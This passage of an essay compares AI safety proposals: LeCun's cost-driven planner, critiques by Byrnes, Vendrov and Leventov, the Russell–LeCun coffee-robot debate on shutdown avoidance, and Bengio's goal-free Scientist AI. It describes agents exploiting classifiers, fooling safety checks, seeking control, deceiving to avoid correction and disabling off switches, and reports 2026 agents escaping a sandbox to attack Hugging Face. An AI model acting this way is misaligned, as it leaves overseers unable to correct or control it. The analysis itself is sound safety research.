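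LeCun's planner limits the second problem further. Byrnes mostly has in mind systems that judge complex plans by the critic's estimate. LeCun's planner needs the critic only to estimate costs beyond its planning horizon. If the world model predicts a penalized event within that horizon, the penalty counts against the plan even if the agent has never experienced it.

### A fixed classifier in a changing latent space

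A reader objected that LeCun's cost module receives latent states, not video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the classifier's task easier, but thought it could make the labeling much harder, because the latent state also reflects how the agent is thinking about what it sees. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of these the agent is representing. The latent space changes as the world model learns, and he could not see how an immutable cost module would keep up with those changes.

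Byrnes later stated this as a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026). If the agent keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually take it into situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops, the old labels lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans toward continued updating, whereas LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed. Byrnes also withdrew his earlier idea that pausing such updates would make an agent less ruthless, and now thinks it leads to things like phobias and risk aversion rather than niceness.

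### Reading the plan before the agent acts

Vendrov (2022), in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, asked what would follow if the first AI to transform the world used this architecture, and was more hopeful than Byrnes on one point. The planner predicts the results of its actions before it acts, so engineers who can decode the latent states could read the plan and reject it if it contains a catastrophic state. For the arm that moves the cup, they might look for a predicted state in which someone's hand is in the way. With a policy network, such as the amortized actor, they would have to infer its aim from its internal activity.

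A commenter on the essay thought that interpretation looked extraordinarily hard in this design and even harder in others. Byrnes sees some promise in it. He writes that if engineers could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could compare what it favors with what they intended, and wouldn't need a perfect intrinsic cost. He also thinks it helps that the world model and the critic are separate, even if each consists of a trillion hard-to-read numbers, because engineers know where each is stored and what it is for.

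Vendrov warned that a powerful agent could learn to predict the safety check and avoid it. If the modules train together, the world model or the configurator might learn habits of action, and the predicted states would then no longer fully explain what the agent does. A planner that responds to every refusal by searching for another plan will also eventually find one that an automatic check wrongly accepts, just as it finds the critic's rare errors. Engineers could avoid this by stopping the agent after a refusal and investigating, but this would make the agent slower.

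Vendrov also expected safety to be hard to predict. The drives are simple and most of the intelligence is in the world model, so safety depends on how the parts interact. He compared the work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers can debug each component alone but still need huge amounts of testing on the road. He thought a catastrophe would depend mostly on how much power the people deploying the agent give it, how long they let it plan and how well they check its plans. He expected such precautions to become more expensive as agents improve, perhaps ten times more for each step like the one from 99% to 99.9% reliability.

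### Leventov's proposed repairs

Roman Leventov answered Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. His *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after the version of LeCun's design with several levels of prediction, proposed an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much the prosocial and self-interested terms each contribute to the agent's plans. Saving energy normally determines how a robot moves its arm, but its plan for a whole day should mostly be about people. If the terms for battery charge or resources had an unusually large influence on the day's plan, the controller would make the agent plan again at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

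This could catch some of the problems with hunger and curiosity, but not the heroin plan. Nearly all of that plan's appeal comes from P, so the controller would record the day as unusually altruistic. To address the classifier's errors, Leventov suggested adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, psychology, epistemology and so on. He admitted that people disagree about these disciplines and that a network might not be able to learn them. Byrnes replied that even if only one opinionated person's standards counted, he would still have no idea what code to write. The new parts would also be learned networks, so the planner could exploit their errors too.

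In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Leventov suggested a better way to handle the changing latent space, which was to slow the world model's learning so that the other modules, and the people supervising them, could keep up. He thought the model's higher levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time. That would help a frozen classifier, but the agent would lose much of the benefit of learning from experience.

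### Why Byrnes expects planners to be more ruthless than language models

By 2025, people could point to language models that mostly behaved decently. Byrnes agreed that they did, but he didn't think this was much evidence of how planners would behave. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that a language model gets most of its competence by imitating people, and picks up human habits and norms as it does so, while a planner gets its competence by searching for actions that lead to a good score.

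He illustrates this with a man named Ahmed standing in line for ice cream. An agent without social drives learns from watching him that people who stand there get ice cream. It can now get ice cream that way if it wants some, but it has no reason to behave like Ahmed. By contrast, a language model trained on text about people standing in line becomes more likely to write that people stand in line, whether or not that serves a goal.

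Byrnes uses invented numbers to show how much imitation contributes. Suppose a network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after all its reinforcement learning. Text prediction then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first number and the last. The conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning may play a larger part in the future, and expects language models to become more ruthless if it does. The Hugging Face break-in fits that expectation, though it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

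*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) calls planners and reinforcement learners "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a mild aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" into maximizing the probability that the human is happy, and drugging people is a candidate plan for doing that. They also turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In LeCun's design, this second change could enter through the labels. If the workers who rate the video don't notice a lie, the classifier learns to penalize only the lies that people notice.

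In July 2026, Byrnes named LeCun's company among the groups trying to build general AI in what he considers the most terrifying way. His essay, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026), also answers the argument from mixed motives. Byrnes argues that an agent that wants a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no safer than one that wants only paperclips, because safety depends on whether the mixture includes concern for people. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank depends on that concern, so he and Byrnes disagree less about mixed motives than about whether engineers can give an agent concern for people.

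Byrnes thinks the problem can be solved. He believes human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people aren't ruthless. He guesses that the brain's mechanisms for compassion and norm-following would take dozens or hundreds of lines of code to write. An agent could care about how it acts as well as about results. LeCun's cost function allows this because it scores every predicted state along the way, so it could penalize a lie whatever the lie achieves.

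The July 2026 *Notes* report his progress in finding those lines. A reward for believing that others feel pleasure would, on its own, produce an agent that drugs everyone. He would add a reward based on what others think of the agent. In people, this kind of reward develops into pride in being honest and helpful, but he isn't sure that such pride would last in an agent far more powerful than anyone who could catch it misbehaving. He currently favors an agent that wants to find out the truth about the dangers of AI and tell people, though he expects that plan to fail too.

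### Which steps depend on the architecture

In the comments on his 2023 essay, Byrnes separated two claims. One is that LeCun's suggested cost would almost certainly produce agents that want to kill us. The other is that nobody has proposed a cost good enough to give strong reason to expect otherwise. The second is much easier to defend, and Leventov's proposals don't refute it. The first depends on several steps with different requirements:

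| Step | Follows from the architecture | Needs high capability | Needs a long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner follows the cost as written, whatever the designers meant | Yes | No | No |
| The planner exploits errors in the classifier | Only if the search reaches them | Some | No |
| The agent seeks control over people | No | Yes | Usually |
| The agent deceives people to avoid correction | No | Yes | Usually |

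A fairly simple robot could exploit its classifier within seconds by pointing its camera at a poster of smiling people, which would make it useless but not dangerous. Byrnes describes a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board and won by asking for moves so far away that its opponent crashed. The program's only objective was to win, but it had no model of anything outside the game, and programmers can patch such tricks one at a time. He thinks patching will fail once an agent can foresee the patches.

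Seeking control can raise an agent's cost at first and lower it later, so whether the agent does it depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a robot's cost rises by 1 for every hour its battery is low. On one night in ten, the operator forgets to charge it and the battery stays low for eight hours, so the expected cost is 0.8 per night. Getting a key to the charging room would prevent this, but the effort adds 3 to the cost. A robot that plans one night ahead leaves the key alone, but one that plans at least four nights ahead gets it, because the expected saving over four nights is 3.2. Over 30 nights, the expected saving is 24.

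A planner that looks only seconds ahead could still try to get the key if its critic had learned, from real or imagined episodes, that robots with access to the charger have lower costs later. To manipulate the operator instead, it would need a world model that predicts how people respond to persuasion, which takes far more capability than moving a cup.

Byrnes argues that nobody lands on the moon without wanting to, so he expects that if planners turn out to lack long-term goals, researchers will treat this as a defect and keep working until they fix it. LeCun's own example of an agent that plans a trip to Paris suggests that longer horizons are part of the aim. But the people who deploy an agent would still choose how far ahead to let it plan, as Vendrov described. A company could keep the horizon short for a robot that clears tables and lose little, but the agents Byrnes worries about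 do work that requires a long horizon, such as running a laboratory for years.

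## The case that explicit objectives make AI controllable by design

Byrnes sees the cost function as the unsolved part of LeCun's design, but LeCun sees it as the main safety advantage. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun described the goal as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Engineers fine-tune a language model on samples of good and bad answers, so they can't be sure how it will respond to a request unlike any of the samples. If an objective-driven agent has a cost term against running into people, the planner applies that term to every plan, including plans for situations that never came up in training.

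LeCun supported the contrast with a formula. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The formula now looks weak as an argument about ability. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his remark that AI can now prove mathematical theorems. Long proofs would be nearly impossible if errors were that common and a model could never recover from one.

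The safety argument is stronger. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely, but a plain language model does not check its output against a rule before producing it. Developers can add a second model to screen the text, but it usually evaluates the wording and doesn't predict what will happen if someone acts on it.

### Penalties and constraints

In LeCun's lecture, the task cost applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way. Each level of planning has its own guardrails, so the agent checks both a high-level plan, such as reaching the airport, and a lower-level one, such as walking to the taxi.

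Engineers can build a guardrail into the search as a penalty or as a hard constraint. Let T be the task cost, and let g(s) be the amount by which a state s breaks the rule, with g(s) = 0 if it keeps the rule. With a penalty of weight w, the planner minimizes

T(s[H]) + w × (g(s[1]) + … + g(s[H]))

With a hard constraint, the planner minimizes T(s[H]) alone, but considers only plans in which g(s[t]) = 0 at every step.

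Suppose a hospital cart has to deliver medicine and stay at least 1 meter from people. Its task cost is the travel time in seconds, and g increases by 1 for every 10 centimeters the cart comes inside that limit. Driving straight past a visitor takes 20 seconds but brings the cart within 40 centimeters at one predicted step, so g is 6 there. Keeping to the far wall takes 30 seconds and using another corridor takes 60, and both routes stay at least 1 meter from people.

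| Situation | Penalty with w = 5 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| All routes open | Far wall (30, against 50 for passing the visitor) | Far wall |
| A bed blocks the far wall | Past the visitor (50, against 60 for the other corridor) | Other corridor |
| A visitor steps right up to the cart | The plan with the lowest total cost | No plan qualifies |

With a penalty, the cart still breaks the rule when the detour is long enough. Raising w to 7 would send the cart down the other corridor, but if that corridor took ten minutes, w would have to be about 97. The charity agent returned to theft for the same reason when someone raised its target. A constraint forbids breaking the rule however long the detour is, but it can't be used to choose between plans that all break it. Engineers therefore have to add a backup rule such as "stop", which is usually fine for a hospital cart but not for an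 aircraft.

LeCun has described guardrails both as penalties and as constraints. His 2022 paper and his lecture add the costs together, which makes guardrails penalties. But in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he said that hard-wired objectives would make it impossible, "by construction", for the system to break its guardrails while carrying out a task. Only a constraint could guarantee that. His company, AMI Labs, says on its website that its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", which is how engineers usually describe a constraint. His case is stronger if guardrails are constraints.

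### The 2019 debate about the coffee robot

LeCun presented much of this case before he published the architecture. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't supply them. Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Intelligence and the drive to dominate came together in our own evolution because intelligence helped primates survive and reproduce. Machines did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

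The classical theory does not rely on any such drive. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with a toy example, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. A robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off first, with probability p, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button whenever p is above 0, even though it has no survival instinct or desire for power.

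Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it holds if pressing the button carries no penalty. If pressing it carries a penalty c, the robot presses only when p is greater than c. Zador and LeCun both gave reasons to expect a penalty. Zador said that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate and might build robots solely to protect humans. LeCun said that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, and compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes.

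Zador's c shrinks as the robot gets stronger, because it depends on the balance of power. Designers can make LeCun's c as large as they like, but only for actions that the safeguard covers. Zador himself mentioned that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. A simple safeguard might miss this action, since a term against harming people would not count against it. Russell replied that researchers also want to prevent robots from doing this.

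LeCun also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. That limits how long the incentive lasts, but the robot still has it while fetching the coffee. The argument also depends on how the designers write the objective. If the robot's goal is for coffee to be on the desk, it may have a reason to stay and guard the cup.

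His third reply was that people can correct objectives. Societies correct children by teaching them and companies by passing laws, and he expected machines to be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell used the same example against him, since a capable company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Facebook's ranking system did not try to stop its engineers from changing it, but that does not show whether a planner would. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting a flawed objective, and each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react.

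LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so objectives must be open to change. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He also said that the AI systems of the time were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective, so they could not spontaneously deviate. That was a reasonable defense of those systems, but his own design uses its objective whenever it plans.

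Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but Russell was not. Bengio also worried that AI systems might foil people's attempts to set safe objectives for them. LeCun answered that people could then build similarly powerful AI systems to set those objectives. Bengio replied that learned critics tend to be biased, which is why reinforcement learning researchers use them to reduce noise in training rather than as the objective.

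Alex Turner later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that nobody had asked how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, given the agent's surroundings and our beliefs about its objective. In the toy case, this means asking how often p is greater than c. He also found a logical slip in the article's subtitle, because even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something that did not evolve could acquire one in another way. Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the 2018 award, described such a way in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). LeCun's planner is designed to create subgoals, and Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can do this will realize that it needs to survive.

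LeCun replied in 2019 that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, again citing orangutans. The way planners value subgoals is better support for his claim. To a planner, a subgoal is worth only the cost it saves, which can't be more than the whole task is worth. If delivering the coffee is worth 1, protecting the delivery can't be worth more than 1, so a penalty of 2 for pressing the button would always outweigh the benefit. This argument holds only if the task cost has a limit.

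### Costs with a floor at zero

LeCun has argued that minimizing costs is safer than maximizing utility. In a tweet reproduced in the forum post *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*, he says that costs have a lower bound at zero, so only a really stupid design could make the machine "diverge", meaning that it endlessly pursues a higher score.

Minimizing a cost is equivalent to maximizing its negative as a utility, but a lower bound on the cost changes the agent's incentives. An agent that maximizes its money always gains by getting more, whereas an agent whose cost reaches zero at $10,000 gains nothing from more money once it is sure of having that amount.

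However, the forum post points out that an agent may never get its cost to zero, because good outcomes often involve trade-offs or limited resources. It then has a reason to acquire whatever would lower the remaining cost. A floor also doesn't limit how high the cost can go. The charity agent's shortfall could not fall below zero, but with a target of a million dollars it was large enough to outweigh the penalty for theft. A fixed penalty can outweigh the task cost every time only if that cost also has a ceiling.

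Uncertainty causes trouble even when a cost has both. Suppose the coffee robot's cost is 0 if there is coffee on the desk and 1 if there isn't, and its plan has a 99% chance of success. Its expected cost is 0.01. Locking the kitchen door so that nobody can interfere raises the chance of success to 99.9% and lowers the expected cost to 0.001, so the robot locks the door if doing so adds no cost. Bostrom's paperclip agent kept inspecting its 32 paperclips for the same reason, although its utility could never exceed 1.

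A penalty on effort can stop this. If each extra action carries a penalty of 0.002, locking the door is still worthwhile, but a further precaution that raises the chance from 99.9% to 99.99% saves only 0.0009, so the robot skips it. To prevent it from locking the door, the designers would have to set the penalty above 0.009 per action. Since each additional nine is worth a tenth of the one before, even a small penalty ends the series early. It does not prevent an action with a small penalty and a large benefit, such as pressing Russell's button when p is high. It also covers only the effort that the designers measure. If they penalize the robot for using its motors, it can still persuade a person to do the work.

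A time limit rules out a different set of plans. If the cost depends only on whether there is coffee on the desk at 9:00, the robot gains nothing from later results, so it has no reason to start a slow project such as buying the coffee company. It can still lock the door, because that takes only a few seconds. The limit also has to be final. If the robot must bring coffee every morning and plans several days ahead, lasting control over the kitchen becomes useful again.

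The robot's incentive to take extra precautions also depends on how the planner handles uncertainty. If the world model predicts only one future, and there is coffee in it, the predicted cost is already zero and locking the door can't lower it. The incentive to raise the chance of coffee from 99% to 99.9% arises when the planner averages over many possible futures. LeCun's design also allows planning for the worst case. Going to 99.9% doesn't lower the worst-case cost, because the worst future still has no coffee in it. But if a precaution removes every failure that the world model can predict, the worst-case cost falls from 1 to 0, and the planner would accept almost any effort cost below 1 to take it.

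### LeCun's position in October 2026

By the fall of 2026, AI agents had caused several incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview published on October 1, LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said.

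The sandbox did leak. Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agent had escaped a controlled environment and reached the internet. But nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they recognized the attack as outside their task. LeCun may mean that they were pursuing the test score their developers had set, but in that sense Russell's coffee robot is also doing what someone asked. The leak is also a problem for LeCun's own approach, because he proposed in a 2024 lecture to solve the alignment problem through trial and error and testing in sandboxes.

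On October 12, LeCun spoke in Seoul. JRJ, a Chinese financial news site (2026), reports his view that the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes his argument for the architecture, which is that a system that acts "has to have the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions" because otherwise nobody can ensure it acts safely. Guardrails on predicted states need that ability. But an agent also needs it to foresee its own shutdown, so better prediction can make both the guardrails and the incentive to avoid shutdown more effective.

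He was more dismissive about takeover. In a Korean report for the news site iNews24, Park Ji-eun (2026) quotes him as calling it science fiction and saying that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is milder than his position in a 2024 lecture, where he said such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic". He added that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

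LeCun also compared AI to jets in the TIME interview, saying that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. The comparison is reassuring only if the early failures of powerful agents are similarly limited. LeCun expects them to be, because he thinks AI will improve gradually in many fields, with no sudden jump to a system that could dominate people. He also told TIME that engineers had not begun to solve the safety of superintelligent AI because they did not yet have a good design for it. Bengio, by contrast, now argues that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

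### What "by construction" guarantees

If the designers use a hard constraint and the planner always respects it, they can guarantee that the agent never starts a plan for which the world model predicts a state, up to step H, that g classifies as a violation. Fine-tuning a language model provides no comparable guarantee. But the world model's predictions can be wrong, so a plan that meets the constraint could still lead to a violation.

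If the hospital cart predicts that it will pass a visitor at 1.1 meters, and its predictions can be off by 30 centimeters, the real distance may be only 80 centimeters. Engineers can keep the real distance to at least 1 meter by requiring a predicted distance of at least 1.3 meters. They can measure the largest error in corridors where they have tested the cart, but the error may be larger in a building unlike the ones they tested. LeCun's lecture lists planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, including how to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain.

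When several futures are possible, designers can require that the rule hold in every predicted future, or they can allow a small chance of breaking it. The stricter requirement still covers only the futures that the world model generates. If the model never generates a future in which a child runs out of a doorway, the cart may pass the door at full speed.

A short planning horizon causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a heavily loaded cart travels at 2 meters per second and needs 4 meters to stop. If it plans one second ahead, it looks only 2 meters down the corridor. By the time it predicts a collision, it can no longer stop, even though each earlier plan satisfied the rule. Control engineers prevent this by also requiring each plan to end in a state from which the machine can stay safe.

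The guarantee also fails whenever the amortized actor chooses an action without the planner. The actor is a network trained on samples of the planner's choices, so its behavior in new situations is about as uncertain as a language model's. Engineers could have the world model check each action first, but that would sacrifice some of the speed the network was meant to provide.

Finally, g has to describe what the designers want to prevent. They can write and test a g for distance, force or temperature, which covers many of the dangers in industrial process control and robotics, two of the uses AMI Labs has in mind. A g for deception or for improper influence over people is much harder to write. It would probably have to be a learned classifier, and the constraint would then let through any plan the classifier wrongly accepts, which is the problem Byrnes described.

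LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles designing laws. But courts can interpret a law when a new case comes up, while a planner treats anything g does not cover as allowed. In the 2019 debate, Bengio compared an AI that exploits such gaps to powerful companies that act legally but immorally. LeCun replied that societies have long used laws to correct companies and governments. He conceded that this occasionally fails and called such failures a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI.

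## The case for keeping prediction separate from goals

Yoshua Bengio accepts the classical theory's account of how a capable machine with a goal would behave. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he advised anyone trying to anticipate stronger agents to "ask what a rational goal-seeker would do" (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*). To avoid that behavior, he would keep the world model but train it without giving it a goal.

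*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. It generates hypotheses about the world and uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but it doesn't choose actions. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

### A predictor with nothing to achieve

The central component is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also computes probabilities, but of the next words, so it can give a popular falsehood a high probability.

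LawZero wants to prevent this by rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualization. It presents measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it. For example, "The earth is flat" becomes "Author A wrote that the earth is flat", which is true. The Predictor must also give a probability to the claim itself, as one possible explanation of why A wrote the sentence. The claim has to fit the rest of the data, including the measurements, so its probability should end up very low.

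Contextualization should also keep human aims out of the network. The Predictor should be able to estimate what the train robber will do without learning to talk like him, whereas Janus's simulator can write his next line. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts this because training on human text brings back a system that can play a malicious character. LawZero's answer is contextualization, but it has so far published only the requirements for this step and no finished method.

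The other safeguard, proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a requirement that training be "consequence-invariant". This means that nothing in training may favor a version of the network because of what that version's answers cause after release. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as the seemingly harmless practice of keeping whichever version forecasts best after release.

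Suppose a bank's depositors react to published forecasts that it will fail, so that a forecast of 5% leads to a 5% chance of failure, 50% leads to 50%, and 95% leads to 95%. All three forecasts are accurate. But forecasters are often scored by squared error, which averages 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.0475 for the other two. Choosing forecasters by this score would favor forecasts that make failure either very unlikely or very likely, with no preference between the two.

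LawZero's Predictor would instead train on a fixed set of data. If asked, it could still predict how each forecast would affect the bank. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, ordinary code would choose among them by a written rule, such as taking the safest. The preference for a solvent bank would then be in code that people can read and change.

LeCun's design already separates the world model from the cost module. However, the world model's predictions help to choose the agent's actions, and the agent keeps learning from the results. LawZero forbids this kind of feedback. Engineers could come closer to LawZero's rule by freezing the world model while the agent works and saving new observations for a later training run.

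### LawZero's safety case

Even with a harmless training signal, training might produce a dangerous network by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of this, under stated assumptions:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The paper groups randomly initialized networks by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper argues only in general terms that R and C should be small.

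The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. According to the attendee's notes in *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), Bengio compared this to winning at Go by luck. If a game takes 100 good moves and each has a 1% chance of being picked at random, the chance of picking all 100 is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

That calculation treats the moves as independent, but a single hidden mechanism that lowered every estimate of harm would produce all the wrong answers at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that networks with such a mechanism would still be rare among those with the same training score, and that training does not directly favor them. This is a counting argument, like the ones Belrose and Pope attacked, but with a reassuring conclusion. It improves on those arguments by including a term, C, for how training selects among the possible networks. But its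 conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of C, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) leaves experiments on the assumptions to future work.

By late 2026, LawZero had also published a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model to identify the sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters all did this easily, often without error. One of the disturbances, dropout, is a standard training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained. If it could, that would be a reason to distrust tests of finished models, but the experiment is not evidence that Scientist AI works. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's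 *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Vetoes and verified limits

LawZero plans to use the Predictor first to veto risky outputs, both its own and those of other AI systems. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% probability. Before releasing that answer, the surrounding code has the Predictor estimate the probability that releasing it would lead to one of the harms on the designers' list. That estimate is 30%, so the code withholds the answer from the user.

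The code also asks how likely the harm is if it withholds the answer. The safety case compares the two probabilities, p₁ with release and p₀ without, and blocks the answer if

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold the designers choose. If p₀ is 0.1% in the toxin case, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 430. This rule measures relative risk. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 30% to 35% multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, although it adds far more risk than one that raises it from 0.001% to 0.1%. Designers would probably want an absolute limit as well.

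In LawZero's version, a neural network estimates the risk, and its estimate can be too low. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a stronger basis for such limits. They propose a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states formally which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that uses both to produce a guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification or a sound upper bound on the chance that it doesn't, meaning that the real chance can't be higher if the world model is right.

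Suppose a controller sets the gate of a dam each day, and the dam generates more electricity the less water it releases. The specification is that the reservoir must not overflow. In the world model, the water rises by at most 10 centimeters on an ordinary day. One day in 100 brings a storm that raises it by up to 50 centimeters, and one day in 10,000 brings an extreme storm that raises it by up to 100 centimeters. The controller may use a setting only if the verified chance of overflow that day is at most 1 in 1,000.

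| Gate | Room left in the reservoir | Upper bound on overflow | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 30 cm | About 1 in 100 | No |
| Half open | 60 cm | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Fully open | 120 cm | 0 | Yes |

The controller picks the half-open gate. The verifier didn't have to simulate every possible storm, because it assumed the largest rise for each kind. Some ordinary storms would raise the water by 30 centimeters or less, so the bound for the closed gate is probably too high, but it can't be too low.

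A controller that ran at a limit of 1 in 1,000 per day would still overflow the dam about once every three years. To keep the chance of an overflow to at most 1 in 1,000 over a whole year, the designers would have to limit each day's risk to about 1 in 365,000, which rules out the half-open gate. The same arithmetic applies to a limit on each action of an AI agent, which may take thousands of actions a day.

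### LeCun and Bengio in February 2026

Bengio and LeCun both spoke at the workshop, held at the Mila institute in Montreal on February 5. According to the attendee's notes, LeCun again argued that guardrails imposed during planning are safer than fine-tuning. Later that month, at a summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. "I completely disagree with the whole premise," LeCun wrote in a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*.

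LeCun agreed that language models are intrinsically unsafe. His reason was that they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". He recommended building systems that can only fulfill the goals people give them, within guardrails, which is the opposite of Bengio's approach. He also doubted that any system could be useful without an objective.

Weather forecasting is a counterexample to that last claim, at least if "objective" means a preference about what happens. People use forecasts for their own purposes, and the forecasting model doesn't need to prefer any particular weather. The Predictor does have an objective in the weaker sense that training reduces a measure of its error.

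The two men agree more about language models than the post suggests, since both blame imitation of people. Bengio also blames reinforcement learning, which he thinks adds goals that nobody wrote down. These implicit goals are his main target. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he could have explained this better. He described the goal-free predictor as a starting point and said the next step in his research is an agent with explicit goals built on it.

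*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues against relying on guardrails attached to explicit goals, because a safety goal will very likely conflict with the main goal, and the agent will then find loopholes in the safety goal. LeCun, by contrast, expects designers to be able to write guardrails without serious loopholes.

### Whether a predictor plus a planner is an agent again

Commenters raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One pointed out that a network trained to classify chess moves by quality plays chess as soon as someone uses its outputs as moves. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. A predictor's answers, by contrast, are selected for truth and don't depend on how people plan to use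 them.

The reply is right about the predictor, but it doesn't cover an agent built from it. Bengio told Wiblin that he would build an agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the agent takes the action with the highest probability, it is an expected utility maximizer. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would disable its off switch whenever that raised its chance of success, unless doing so violated the safety goal.

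Separating prediction from goals still helps. If the Predictor has no goal that depends on the result, no such goal can lead it to understate the chance that a plan involves the switch, so a person or a program can ask it for that estimate before the agent acts. But a planner that keeps submitting plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose risk the Predictor underestimates, as Byrnes argued about critics. LawZero's safety case does not cover adversarial questions or agents built on the Predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can cover an agent if the training changes somewhat, and LawZero describes this as current research.

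### Specifying harm and trusting the model

A list of harms can have gaps just as a cost function can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a complete list of unacceptable behaviors would be impossibly long, and that this is a problem for formal verification too. It proposes considering every plausible reading of the specification and blocking any action whose chance of violating even one of them exceeds a set limit.

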